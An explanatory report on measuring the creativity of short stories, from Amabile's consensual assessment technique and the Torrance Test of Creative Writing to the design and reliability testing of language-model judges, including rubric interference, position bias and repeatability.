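Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique (1982) doesn't give raters a definition of creativity. It treats a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. Amabile did define creativity, as a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task, but only for theoretical purposes.

*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) sets out rules for rating creativity. Raters need experience in the field. They work alone, without training or criteria from the researcher, and each sees the products in a different random order. They compare the products with one another rather than with the greatest works in the field. If the technique hasn't been used for a task before, they also rate technical quality and perhaps aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can check whether the creativity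 ratings merely reflect those qualities.

*Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 2004) tried this on 103 stories by American eighth-graders, written for many different school assignments. Thirteen experts, a mix of writers, editors, teachers and psychologists, rated every story on a six-point scale. The researchers suggested sorting the stories into three piles and then splitting each pile in two. The experts worked by post and didn't discuss their ratings. Raters get little guidance. The instructions in an earlier study by Baer included the line "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery".

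The experts' ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. This measure, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha, estimates the reliability of the whole panel's combined score. It is usually very close to the result of the Spearman–Brown formula, which Amabile originally used:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between two of them. With 13 raters, an r of only 0.55 is enough to produce 0.94, so a very reliable panel can consist of experts who agree only moderately. Baer and colleagues also looked at three random pairs of experts, whose correlations averaged 0.76. That would imply a panel reliability of about 0.98, so these pairs probably agreed more than most. The stories also varied unusually widely in quality, which Baer and colleagues give as the likely reason for the high alpha.

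Hennessey and colleagues go further and treat agreement between suitable raters as validity by definition. But raters can agree while something irrelevant affects all of them. In one of Hennessey's experiments, students rated collages by children and adults. One group learned the artists' true ages, another got false ages, and a third got none. Both groups that got ages, true or false, gave higher creativity ratings than the third. Agreement was high in all three groups, so the level of agreement did not reveal this effect.

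### Should the criteria be written down?

Supporters of Amabile's technique have a serious objection to rubrics. Hennessey and colleagues think it may be impossible to state objective criteria for creativity, and Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, point out that preset criteria are rare in practice because creativity includes the unexpected. A rubric based on past good stories might penalise a story that is good in a new way. The technique's reputation strengthens the objection. Even Cseh and Jeffries, in their critical review *A Scattered CAT*, acknowledge that it is known as a "gold standard".

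Other people can inspect and reuse written criteria. When an expert gives a story 2 out of 6, nobody else knows why, and another panel may have different tastes. With written questions, a critic can object to a particular question, a second team can ask the same ones, and researchers can see exactly which questions two raters answer differently.

This matters more when the rater is a language model. Amabile's technique relies on people with experience in a field, and it is far from clear that a model has an equivalent. If several models agree that a story is creative, it may be because they learned from similar text. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) also favours separate measures for individual features of a narrative over a single benchmark of narrative quality.

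Examples can convey a standard that is hard to put into words. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study in which Dollinger and Shafran showed non-experts 16 drawings with experts' ratings. The non-experts then rated a new set, and their ratings correlated at 0.91 with the experts'. This method doesn't require a definition of creativity, but it does require experts to rate the examples first.

### Writing the fourteen questions

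Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, places Amabile's method at the opposite end of the spectrum from Torrance's tests. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW) uses Torrance's four headings but, like Amabile's method, relies on experts, who both write the questions and answer them. It also gives the experts written criteria, which Amabile's method does not allow.

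To create it, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (*Art or Artifice*, 2023) recruited eight people with a background in creative writing, including university teachers, students on fiction degrees and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to suggest up to five measures under each heading, without a story in front of them. They then read a short piece from *The New Yorker* and refined their lists, which totalled 126 measures.

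Many of the measures overlapped. For example, one expert wanted "developed 3D characters", and another asked whether the piece makes a flat character complex. Three of the researchers sorted the measures into 14 groups and chose the most fully worded measure from each. GPT-4 rephrased the chosen measures as yes/no questions where needed and drafted a longer explanation of each question, which three experts checked and edited.

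One of the eight experts, a lecturer, contributed to ten of the 14 groups and was the only source of the questions about endings and emotional balance. The headings lost much of their original meaning. "Fluency" now covers pacing, the balance of scene and summary, figurative language, the ending and coherence, which are mostly matters of craft and have little to do with the number of ideas.

### Applying the test to 48 stories

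Chakrabarty and colleagues then took 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and summarised each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story from every summary. The first drafts were usually too short, so the researchers had the models rewrite them, up to 20 times, until they were within 200 words of the original. This kept length from affecting the ratings, but so much expansion may have made the stories worse.

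Ten new experts judged the stories: four teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with postgraduate degrees. They read the four versions of each plot in shuffled order, without authors' names, and gave a reason for every answer. Three experts judged each set of four, which produced 2,016 answers. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the questions, or about 12 out of 14. Claude's stories passed 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%.

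The table lists shortened versions of the questions. Its last two columns show how closely the experts agreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa) and how closely GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with the majority of the experts (Cohen's kappa).

| Heading | Question, in short | *New Yorker* pass rate | Experts' kappa | GPT-4's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Do the parts form a satisfying whole? | 92% | 0.27 | −0.01 |
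| | Is the pacing balanced? | 94% | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| | Is there a good balance of scene and summary? | 92% | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| | Is the figurative language sophisticated? | 89% | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| | Does the ending feel earned? | 92% | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Flexibility | Are inner life and outward action in balance? | 92% | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| | Are there diverse, convincing perspectives? | 72% | 0.44 | 0.26 |
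| | Are the turns both surprising and appropriate? | 89% | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Originality | Would an average reader get an original idea from it? | 75% | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| | Is it free of clichés? | 92% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Is the form original? | 64% | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Elaboration | Is the world believable to the senses? | 94% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| | Are the characters complex enough? | 61% | 0.31 | 0.02 |
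| | Is there meaning below the surface? | 89% | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The experts' average kappa was 0.41, which indicates moderate agreement. Coherence tied for the lowest agreement, though it might seem one of the easier qualities to check. The wording is a likely cause, since the full question asks whether the whole is "unified, engaging, and satisfying". A story can be unified but dull, so the experts have to decide which word matters most.

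### Why adding up the questions helps

The experts agreed more closely on how many questions a story passed than on which ones. Their totals had a Pearson correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. Many disagreements on individual questions cancel out when the 14 answers are added up. For example, if one expert passes a story on pacing and fails its ending, while another does the reverse, they disagree on both questions, but both experts count one pass from the pair.

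The Spearman–Brown formula also works for questions if n is the number of questions and r is the experts' typical correlation on one of them. Using the average kappa of 0.41 as a rough value for r gives

14 × 0.41 / (1 + 13 × 0.41) = 0.91

This is well above 0.69, because the formula assumes that all the questions measure the same quality and that an expert's errors on them are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold here. The questions cover different qualities, and an expert who dislikes a story may mark it down on several questions at once, so those errors add up instead of cancelling.

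The mix of stories probably raised the correlation too. On average, the *New Yorker* stories passed about 12 questions, and the three models' stories passed between one and four. Two experts could therefore have similar totals mainly because both recognised the professional's version. Agreement on the 36 model-written stories alone could be much lower.

A story can also earn a high total without being original. Only three of the 14 questions cover originality, so a well-crafted story could fail all three and still score 11, close to the *New Yorker* average. Such a story would not count as creative under the standard definition, so anyone using the TTCW to measure creativity rather than general literary quality should report the originality questions separately.

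Some questions may count the same quality twice. One expert found it hard to discuss pacing without discussing scene and summary, and pass rates on the pacing question and the scene-and-summary question differed by at most three percentage points in all four groups of stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected some overlap but did not measure it. Overlapping questions can make a total score more reliable while giving one quality extra weight.

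### What a model can find in the text

In 2023, the same three models were also the first AI judges to answer the test's questions. Their average kappa with the majority of the experts was about what chance would produce: 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude 1.3. These models are long out of date, and a later section covers newer judges, but their results on individual questions still help show what a judge needs to find.

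One question is, "Does the writer make the fictional world believable at the sensory level?" Before answering, the model had to list details that appeal to each of the five senses. Almost any story of this length contains such details, like a creaking stair or the smell of salt, so listing them doesn't settle whether the world is believable. GPT-4's kappa was 0.00, which is also what a judge gets if it gives every story the same answer.

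Another question is, "Is the story an original piece of writing without any cliches?" A model has an advantage here because it has learned from enough text to recognise an overused phrase. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more on this question than on any other, with a kappa of 0.31. The instructions were confusing, though, because the model had to consider whether clichés harmed the story and then answer whether it had any at all. The experts passed 92% of the *New Yorker* stories, so they probably tolerated an occasional cliché. A judge that took "any" literally would be much harsher.

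Subtext is harder because the text doesn't state it. In the short story from the start of this report, Mara dives into the sea although she has never learned to swim. A model could explain that the water stands for her fear of leaving the lighthouse, and nothing in the story would prove it wrong. The model could write a similar explanation for almost any story.

GPT-4's explanations could be convincing. For a *New Yorker* story about a couple at the beach, its explanation cited the man's failure to realise that the woman has gone into the water as a sign of emotional distance. One of the experts pointed to the same moment. But a good explanation for one story doesn't show that a judge can recognise when subtext is missing. The experts agreed unusually well on this question (0.66), so their disagreements can't explain GPT-4's kappa of 0.00.

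On several fluency questions, Claude 1.3 agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict, with kappas as low as −0.23. Self-preference may be one reason, since the three judges had written three-quarters of the stories, but these figures alone can't establish it.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to the models. The experts read four versions of a plot together and could revise their answers, while each prompt contained only one story. The researchers added example answers to the prompts for a couple of questions, but this brought no significant gain. Later researchers added reference stories, which the next section discusses.

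### What the fourteen questions leave out

The experts who applied the TTCW mostly thought it was thorough, but two wanted a question about voice, meaning the distinctive and consistent way a story sounds. Another said that some stories failed questions about form or multiple viewpoints but "were excellent". This expert could see that a story was good, but the rubric had no place to record why, which is the problem that supporters of Amabile's technique object to.

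Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that the test may favour Western literary fiction because its authors came from that background. They give several examples:

- The question about diverse perspectives may penalise a story that deliberately stays with one character.
- Questions about balance may penalise experimental work that mixes narrative techniques.
- The question about endings favours closure, which writers in the tradition of Bertolt Brecht often avoid on purpose.
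- The question about form may undervalue a writer who does something creative within a strict traditional structure, such as a myth.

The choice of stories adds to this problem. The experts refined their measures after reading a piece from *The New Yorker*, all the human-written stories came from the same magazine, and the prompt told the models to write in its style. The results are good evidence that these models wrote poor *New Yorker* stories in 2023, but much weaker evidence of how a folk tale, a fantasy story or fiction from another literary tradition would score on the test.

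Amabile's technique handles cultural differences more easily than a written rubric because local raters can use their own standards. Hennessey and colleagues report a study in which teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea rated collages and stories by local children, with high agreement in all four countries. That agreement doesn't make high scores from different countries equivalent. Experts from the relevant tradition would need to revise a written rubric's questions, and a "not applicable" answer would keep a story with one narrator from failing a question about multiple narrators.

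## Choosing the form of the judge's prompt

Choosing the criteria leaves most of the prompt undecided. A prompt could give the judge the fourteen TTCW questions all at once or one at a time, with or without a description of what counts as a pass, and with one story or two. The evidence on these choices is uneven, and some of it comes from only a few dozen stories.

### A holistic score or a checklist

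A holistic score takes one call and lets the judge credit qualities that nobody thought to list. Baer's experts rated the eighth-graders' stories this way. But a single number can hide what the judge overlooked. Chen and colleagues, who built LongJudgeBench to test AI judges on long texts, describe a user who needed to simulate an electric field around a catalyst without knowing which way the molecule was facing. The user got back a report of about 12,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with only a few sentences on that problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. A checklist could have included the question "Does the report explain how to choose the field's direction?", and the judge would have had to look for the answer.

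Checklists suit consistency because each question can give the judge something specific to look for. They are harder to write for stories, because the questions have to apply to every story and so tend to be either easy to pass or nearly as vague as a holistic score. Adding up the answers also weights every question equally unless someone sets other weights. A reasonable compromise is to use a checklist and also get an overall score in a separate call. A story that fails half the checklist but gets a high overall score is worth having a person read, since the checklist may be missing something.

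### One call or several

Putting every criterion in one prompt is much cheaper than giving each its own. Judging the 48 TTCW stories on 14 questions then takes 48 calls instead of 672. But including one criterion can affect how the judge rates the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), from Peking University and Tencent, measures this effect and calls it rubric interference.

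In one experiment, models judged the same replies with each criterion alone and then with up to ten criteria together. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but all verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. On ResearchQA, where the judge scores answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, the average gap between joint and separate scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

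Reordering the criteria or adding unrelated ones also changed the judges' scores. Qwen3-14B gave all the same scores on only 26% of ResearchQA answers when the criteria were shuffled, and Qwen3-32B did so on only 20% when criteria from unrelated conversations were added. Randomness doesn't explain these changes, because the models repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again.

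In one example, a judge graded a plausible but imprecise answer that cited no source. It gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it scored them in separate calls, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality in a joint call. The joint call moved the scores apart, whereas a halo effect would have pulled them together, so interference between criteria can distort scores in either direction.

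Separate verdicts are more stable, but there is little evidence that they are more accurate. The researchers had no human ratings for this comparison, so they used GPT-4.1 as the standard. Qwen3-32B agreed with it slightly more often in separate calls (83.0%) than in joint ones (81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed with it less often in separate calls (72.9%) than in joint ones (77.3%). The researchers acknowledge that related criteria can sometimes give a judge useful context. They also didn't test stories.

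Separate calls are still safer when the individual scores matter, such as when reporting originality apart from the rest of the TTCW. If the budget only allows joint calls, every text should get the same criteria in the same order. The interference will remain, but it won't come from differences between prompts.

### A bare scale or described anchors

Murugadoss and colleagues compared three prompts that gave the judge increasing amounts of detail. The first asked for a quality score between 1 (bad) and 5 (very good). The second added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality". The third added a definition and a description of each score. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the first prompt, 0.468 with the second and 0.469 with the third, so nearly all the gain came from naming the criterion.

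The full rubric helped more on the two collections of stories. Averaged over the judges, the correlation rose from 0.262 to 0.318 on one and from 0.273 to 0.340 on the other. The criteria for these stories included empathy and surprise, and models probably interpret those less consistently than fluency. The third prompt added the definition and the anchors together, so the experiment can't show which helped. The experiment also used only models from 2024 or earlier as judges.

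### Whether adding a rubric helps

LongJudgeBench, from June 2026, tests newer judges on much longer texts, averaging about 9,250 tokens. Chen and colleagues ran eight judges (counting Qwen3-32B twice, with and without its "thinking" mode) on six collections of texts that experts had already judged. They tested each judge first with plain instructions and then with a rubric for the task. For most tasks, accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge orders as the experts did.

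| Task | What the judge does | Average accuracy without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-research reports, first collection | Scores each report | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Deep-research reports, second collection | Scores each report | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | Ranks four surveys | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Content of scientific surveys | Ranks four surveys | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Creative writing | Picks the better of two | 0.58 | 0.58 |
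| Final answer after long reasoning | Marks it right or wrong | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Insight in medical reviews | Picks the better of two | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Adding a rubric helped most on the first collection of deep-research reports, which are long reports a model writes after searching for sources. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.47 to 0.71 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.38 to 0.69. The eight judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 without a rubric and from 0.69 to 0.72 with one, so having a rubric mattered more than the choice of model.

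On creative writing, six of the eight judges got slightly worse. Qwen3-Max went from 0.588 to 0.586, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.58. Only GPT-5.2 improved, from 0.53 to 0.57, which is 24 more correct verdicts out of 526.

The choice of texts is probably part of the reason. The creative pairs come from WritingPreferenceBench, which *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced. The paper excluded texts with factual or grammatical errors and matched each pair for length. Professional evaluators then scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance, and the benchmark kept only pairs where at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text. With the obvious differences gone, prompted judges averaged 53.9% on the full set of 1,800 pairs, barely above chance. A rubric can remind a judge to check whether a research report covers the question, but it can't do much for a judge that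 can't identify which of two error-free, equally long stories has fresher images.

The two tasks also differ in form, which complicates the comparison. Judges scored the research reports one at a time, and a tie between two reports counted as an error unless the experts had also tied them. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini put more pairs in the right order than in the wrong one (its average Kendall's tau was 0.23), yet its accuracy was only 0.38, so many of its errors must have been ties. A rubric with several criteria produces finer scores and fewer ties. Fewer ties can't fully explain the improvement, because the judges' average Spearman correlation with the experts also rose, from 0.37 to 0.49. But the creative task was already pairwise, so it had less to gain from a reduction in ties.

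The "creative writing" in the benchmark is also broad, covering eight genres that include poetry, humour, advertising and functional documents. Criteria general enough for all of them may not help a judge much with any one.

These results don't necessarily contradict the gains that Murugadoss and colleagues found on stories. In their test, the judge scored one named quality at a time, and the rubric explained which quality the raters meant. In LongJudgeBench, the judge had to predict an overall preference between two similar texts. A rubric seems to help much more when the judge would otherwise lack the right criteria than when it has them but can't detect the difference between the texts.

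A rubric can make a judge worse, as it did for evaluating the content of scientific surveys (their factual accuracy, coverage and depth). This may be because a judge prompted to look for coverage favours long texts, and one of the automatic systems wrote surveys twice as long as the human-written ones.

### One text or two

Pointwise scores often bunch together. EQ-Bench, a family of benchmarks that use AI judges, replaced the first version of its creative-writing test in 2024 because too many models were scoring near the top. Another benchmark, in which models write short stories containing ten assigned elements, now compares stories in pairs instead of scoring them from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains that the new ratings are relative and can't be combined with the old scores, so Epoch AI's record of the benchmark stops in August 2025.

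Comparing two texts may be easier than scoring one, and EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes it as easier, but comparison can also make some biases worse. In *The Comparative Trap* (2025), judges preferred wordy and authoritative answers more strongly when they compared two answers directly than when they assessed each one alone. To counter this, the researchers had the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them. This improved results on a benchmark designed to mislead judges and did better than pointwise scoring on MT-Bench.

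Pairwise judges can also favour a text because of its position. LongJudgeBench tested this by swapping the two texts in each pair. On the creative pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position both times in 62% of cases, compared with 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6. DeepSeek still had the higher accuracy, 0.58 against 0.56.

A judge that picks the same position in both orders is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on that pair is 50%. If DeepSeek declared no ties, its accuracy on the pairs where its preference stayed the same after the swap must have been about 72%, since 0.62 × 0.50 + 0.38 × 0.72 = 0.58. The same calculation for Kimi gives about 57%. A researcher who kept only the consistent preferences would get more accurate verdicts from DeepSeek, but for only 38% of the pairs.

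EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 combines pointwise and pairwise judging. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, it uses 32 writing prompts with three attempts at each, so every model writes 96 pieces. The prompts concentrate on things models find difficult, such as humour, romance and keeping track of where people are in a room. The evaluation then has three stages:

1. A judge scores each piece on its own against a rubric. The average is the model's rubric score, which also gives it a provisional place in the ranking.
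2. The judge compares the model's pieces with those of its neighbours in the ranking. It picks a winner on each criterion and marks the size of the win with one to five plus signs.
3. A rating system converts the results into Elo ratings, giving more weight to clear wins. The model then gets new opponents, and the process repeats until the ratings settle.

Elo ratings come from chess. In the standard version, if one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is

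1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead to about 91%. These percentages are approximate for Creative Writing v3 because the size of each win also affects the ratings.

Scoring models with a rubric first reduces the number of pairwise comparisons needed. Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and most would match a strong model with a weak one and reveal little. The scores give a rough ranking, and pairwise comparisons then separate models with similar scores. However, both stages depend on an AI judge, so a bias such as a preference for ornate prose could raise a model's rubric score and also help it win comparisons.

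Elo ratings and rubric scores are easy to confuse. LLM Stats lists Grok-4.1 Thinking at 1,721.9 and a Qwen3 model at 87.5% on the same leaderboard, which only makes sense if the first is an Elo rating and the second a rubric score. EQ-Bench 3, a related test of emotional intelligence, reports the two separately. Its Elo rating comes only from pairwise comparisons, and its 0-to-10 scores for traits such as warmth and moralising only describe a model's style.

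### Reasons before or after the score

A language model writes its reply in order, so its analysis can inform the score only if the analysis comes first. Otherwise, the analysis can only justify a score already given.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the TTCW stories to test the effect of asking the judge for an analysis before its score. With the original prompt, Claude 3.5's ranking of the model-written stories had an average Spearman correlation of 0.14 with the experts' ranking. When the prompt asked for an analysis first, the correlation rose to 0.45. For Qwen2-72B it rose from −0.12 to 0.16. The new prompt also differed from the original in other ways, and some of the original questions already asked for a little analysis, so putting the analysis before the score may not explain all of the improvement.

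Longer reasoning can make a judge less accurate. In LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before replying, raised its accuracy on creative writing from 0.61 to 0.64 but lowered its average over all tasks from 0.58 to 0.53. A sensible default is a short analysis tied to the criterion, which takes little compute and lets a person see what the judge picked out.

### With or without a reference text

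For tasks with a right answer, a reference gives the judge an answer key. In LongJudgeBench, giving judges the reference answer raised their average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.82 when they had to decide whether a model's final answer was correct. Adding a rubric as well did not improve average accuracy further. LongJudgeBench did not test references on creative writing because it had no appropriate ones.

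A reference story can't be an answer key, but it can show the judge what good work looks like. Li and colleagues used the *New Yorker* stories in this way. For each TTCW question, the judge reads the original story and a model's story with the same plot, then decides whether the model's story is significantly better (+2), slightly better (+1), the same (0), slightly worse (−1) or significantly worse (−2). It does this twice, with the stories in the opposite order the second time. If L⁺ is the model's story rated against the original and L⁻ is the original rated against the model's story, then the model's story passes the question when

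L⁺ − L⁻ ≥ −2

The model's story passes even if the judge calls it slightly worse than the one from *The New Yorker* in both orders. In that case L⁺ is −1 and L⁻ is +1, so the difference is −2. The total score is the number of passes out of 14.

With Claude 3.5 as the judge, these totals put 75% of pairs in the same order as the experts did, compared with 64% for the original prompt. The test had 36 pairs, from three model-written stories for each of 12 plots, so the gain was only four pairs (27 right instead of 23). One of the three models, GPT-3.5, was also much weaker than the others, and a judge that ranked its story last would get two of the three pairs right on any plot where the experts also ranked it last.

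The researchers also chose the cutoff of −2 because it worked best on these same stories. Claude's correlation with the experts is 0.49 with that cutoff, but 0.37 with −1 and 0.20 with −3. Such large changes suggest the exact figures depend heavily on a few stories.

They then tried the method on a second collection, with ten texts for each of five storylines. The reference for each storyline was a story by GPT-4, because GPT-4's stories had the highest human ratings. Qwen2-72B improved from 72% to 78% of pairs, but GPT-4o got 78% with or without the method.

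References therefore look most useful for judges that do badly without them. On the TTCW stories, Claude's correlation was 0.42 with a reference alone, 0.45 with the instruction to analyse first alone, and 0.49 with both, so either one gave most of the benefit. Analysis is usually easier to use because it doesn't require a good story with the same plot. Li and colleagues warn that a reference can bias the judge towards its style, and that comparing weak stories with a reference doesn't separate them if the judge rates them all significantly worse.

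### A rubric written by people or by a model

It took a group of experts to write the TTCW, but a model can write a rubric in seconds. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studies whether such rubrics work, using a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models wrote criteria, definitions and scales for four tasks: chatting, following instructions, summarising news and summarising biomedical papers. The models then scored texts using their own rubrics, human-written rubrics and, for two of the tasks, each other's rubrics.

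The models usually wrote rubrics with five to eight criteria per task, and many of these matched criteria that people had chosen. But two judges can interpret the same criterion differently. GPT-4o's rubric for chat had seven criteria, including coherence, depth and creativity. When different models applied it to the same replies, the intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.78 for depth and 0.73 for coherence, but only 0.40 for creativity, the lowest of the seven. On biomedical summaries, the correlation was below 0.20 for every criterion tested.

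The paper concludes that models apply their own rubrics more reliably than human-written ones, but its chat results suggest the opposite. The researchers scored each reply with and without example scores in the prompt. Averaged over the five models, the judge's score stayed the same 76% of the time with the models' own rubrics and 85% of the time with the human-written ones. The rubrics may have used scales of different lengths, which would affect these percentages. The results therefore don't settle the question, but they give a reason to doubt that a model understands a rubric better because it wrote it.

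A model is more useful for a first draft. It can suggest criteria that people forgot and turn rough notes into clear questions, as GPT-4 did for the TTCW. People still have to decide what they mean by each criterion, and often they can do so only by trying the rubric. Siro and colleagues mention earlier work on "criteria drift", in which people change their criteria as they read more outputs. It therefore makes sense to revise the draft on a small set of stories, then stop changing the wording and use new stories for the evaluation.

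### A worked prompt for originality

A first attempt at a prompt for originality might look like this:

> You are an expert literary critic. Rate how creative and original this story is from 1 to 10, then explain your rating.
>
> […]

A revised version for stories about a lighthouse keeper could be:

> **Task.** Judge the originality of the short story below. Other prompts cover its prose, its emotional effect and whether its plot makes sense, so ignore them.<br>
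> **Brief.** Every author received this instruction: "Write about a lighthouse keeper's last night of the season."<br>
> **Definition.** Originality is how far the premise, plot, form and images differ from what a regular reader of short stories would expect from this brief. Do not judge whether the unusual choices succeed.<br>
> **Steps.** Quote the most and least predictable passages. For each, say in one sentence what the reader would have expected. If the story's form is unusual, describe it. Then choose a score.<br>
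> **Scores.** 1 = the reader could predict the premise, the plot and most of the images. 2 = a predictable story with one or two fresh details. 3 = a familiar premise with at least one major unexpected turn. 4 = an unexpected premise or form, with some stock elements. 5 = both the premise and its treatment are unexpected almost throughout.<br>
> **Story.** […]<br>
> **Output.** Give the quotations and explanations, then the score alone on the last line.

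The first change is to ask about originality alone. "Creative" usually includes whether an idea works, so the first prompt leaves the judge to decide how much effectiveness should count. Under the revised prompt, the lighthouse keeper's shuffled fuel records can get a 5 for originality, and a separate call can give them a low score for effectiveness. The researcher can then decide how to combine the two scores. Leaving prose and emotional effect out of the prompt should also reduce interference and halo effects, although the judge still sees the prose and may be swayed by it.

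The prompt includes the brief so that the judge doesn't credit or penalize the author for a subject they didn't choose. Without it, a judge that rarely sees stories about lighthouse keepers might reward every one for its setting, while another might mark them all down for using a stock character. The definition also specifies the kind of reader whose expectations count.

The new scale has five scores, each with a description, instead of ten without descriptions. The evidence that descriptions help is mixed. They improved agreement on stories in one study but made almost no difference for creative writing in LongJudgeBench. But the human raters who later check the judge will need the same descriptions, or they may disagree with it simply because they use the numbers differently.

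The explanation now comes before the score, and the judge has to quote evidence both for and against originality, because a judge that only has to look for originality can find a little in almost any story. The quotations also let a person check the reasoning, and a later section covers how to use them to repair a judge. In Mara's story, the most predictable passage is the rescue, and the least predictable is probably the detail that a lighthouse keeper never learned to swim. With these anchors, the story would most likely get a 2.

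The revised prompt omits "expert literary critic" because the phrase doesn't tell the judge what to look for. This is the least important change, and Li and colleagues used a similar phrase in their prompt.

These revisions are guesses until someone compares the scores with human ratings, especially since small changes in wording can shift a judge's creativity scores. If the judge gives nearly every story a 2 or a 3, the same definition can go into a pairwise prompt that has the judge quote the most and least predictable passages from each story separately, then choose the more original story or declare a tie. Running the prompt again with the stories in the opposite order would show whether order affects the choice.

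## Testing the judge for unstable scores and systematic errors

With the revised prompt, a judge would most likely give Mara's story a 2 for originality. Before comparing that score with human ratings, a researcher can check whether the judge would give the same score again and whether anything other than originality affects it. Most of these checks need no human ratings, so they are easy to run early. Each of the five basic tests changes at most one thing.

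| Test | What changes | What a different score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | Nothing | Randomness in the model or the service running it |
| Reword the rubric | The wording, but not the meaning | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Swap the texts | The order of the texts | A preference for a position |
| Change the judge | The model | Different standards in different models |
| Change the version | The release of one model | A shift in standards between releases |

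Repeated scoring comes first because the other tests depend on it. If the score for Mara's story moves between 2 and 3 when nothing has changed, a move from 2 to 3 after rewording is weak evidence that the rewording had an effect.

### Repeating the same call

A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Higher values make it pick less likely tokens more often.

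In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts at a temperature of 0.6. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement.

| Judge | Does the summary fit the article? | Which MT-Bench reply is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
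| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

Stability also depended heavily on the criterion. When scoring SummEval summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly stable on coherence and consistency but very unstable on fluency. The fluency scores may be more stable than their low alpha suggests, because alpha, like kappa, can be misleadingly low when nearly all the scores are the same.

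Running a judge more often does not raise its alpha, because alpha estimates how well one run matches another. Combining the runs can improve accuracy, though. On the summaries with yes-or-no labels, a majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried turning off random sampling, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They concluded that this hurts accuracy, but the loss is probably small, since it was no more than one standard deviation of the single runs.

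Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical scores. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge 200 samples per task ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The scores still varied, with an average standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI does not promise identical outputs even under these settings.

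### Why some judges look more repeatable than others

A much larger audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), found that judges give similar scores when they score the same essay again. It tested language models the way exam boards test human examiners. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, at least three times each at a temperature of 0.7. The exam has five criteria, each scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a maximum total of 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection with scores from two trained raters for every essay. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. The study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

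The audit measures repeatability with a quantity called dependability:

φ(k) = σ²(essay) / (σ²(essay) + σ²(run) / k)

Here σ²(essay) is the variance between essays, σ²(run) is the variance between runs on the same essay, and k is the number of runs averaged. The average variances were 13,716 and 1,877, so a single run gives 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88. Nine judges reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two.

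Temperature can't explain why the audit's judges look so much more stable than the ones in *Rating Roulette*, since the audit used a slightly higher temperature (0.7 versus 0.6). Within the audit, though, setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge.

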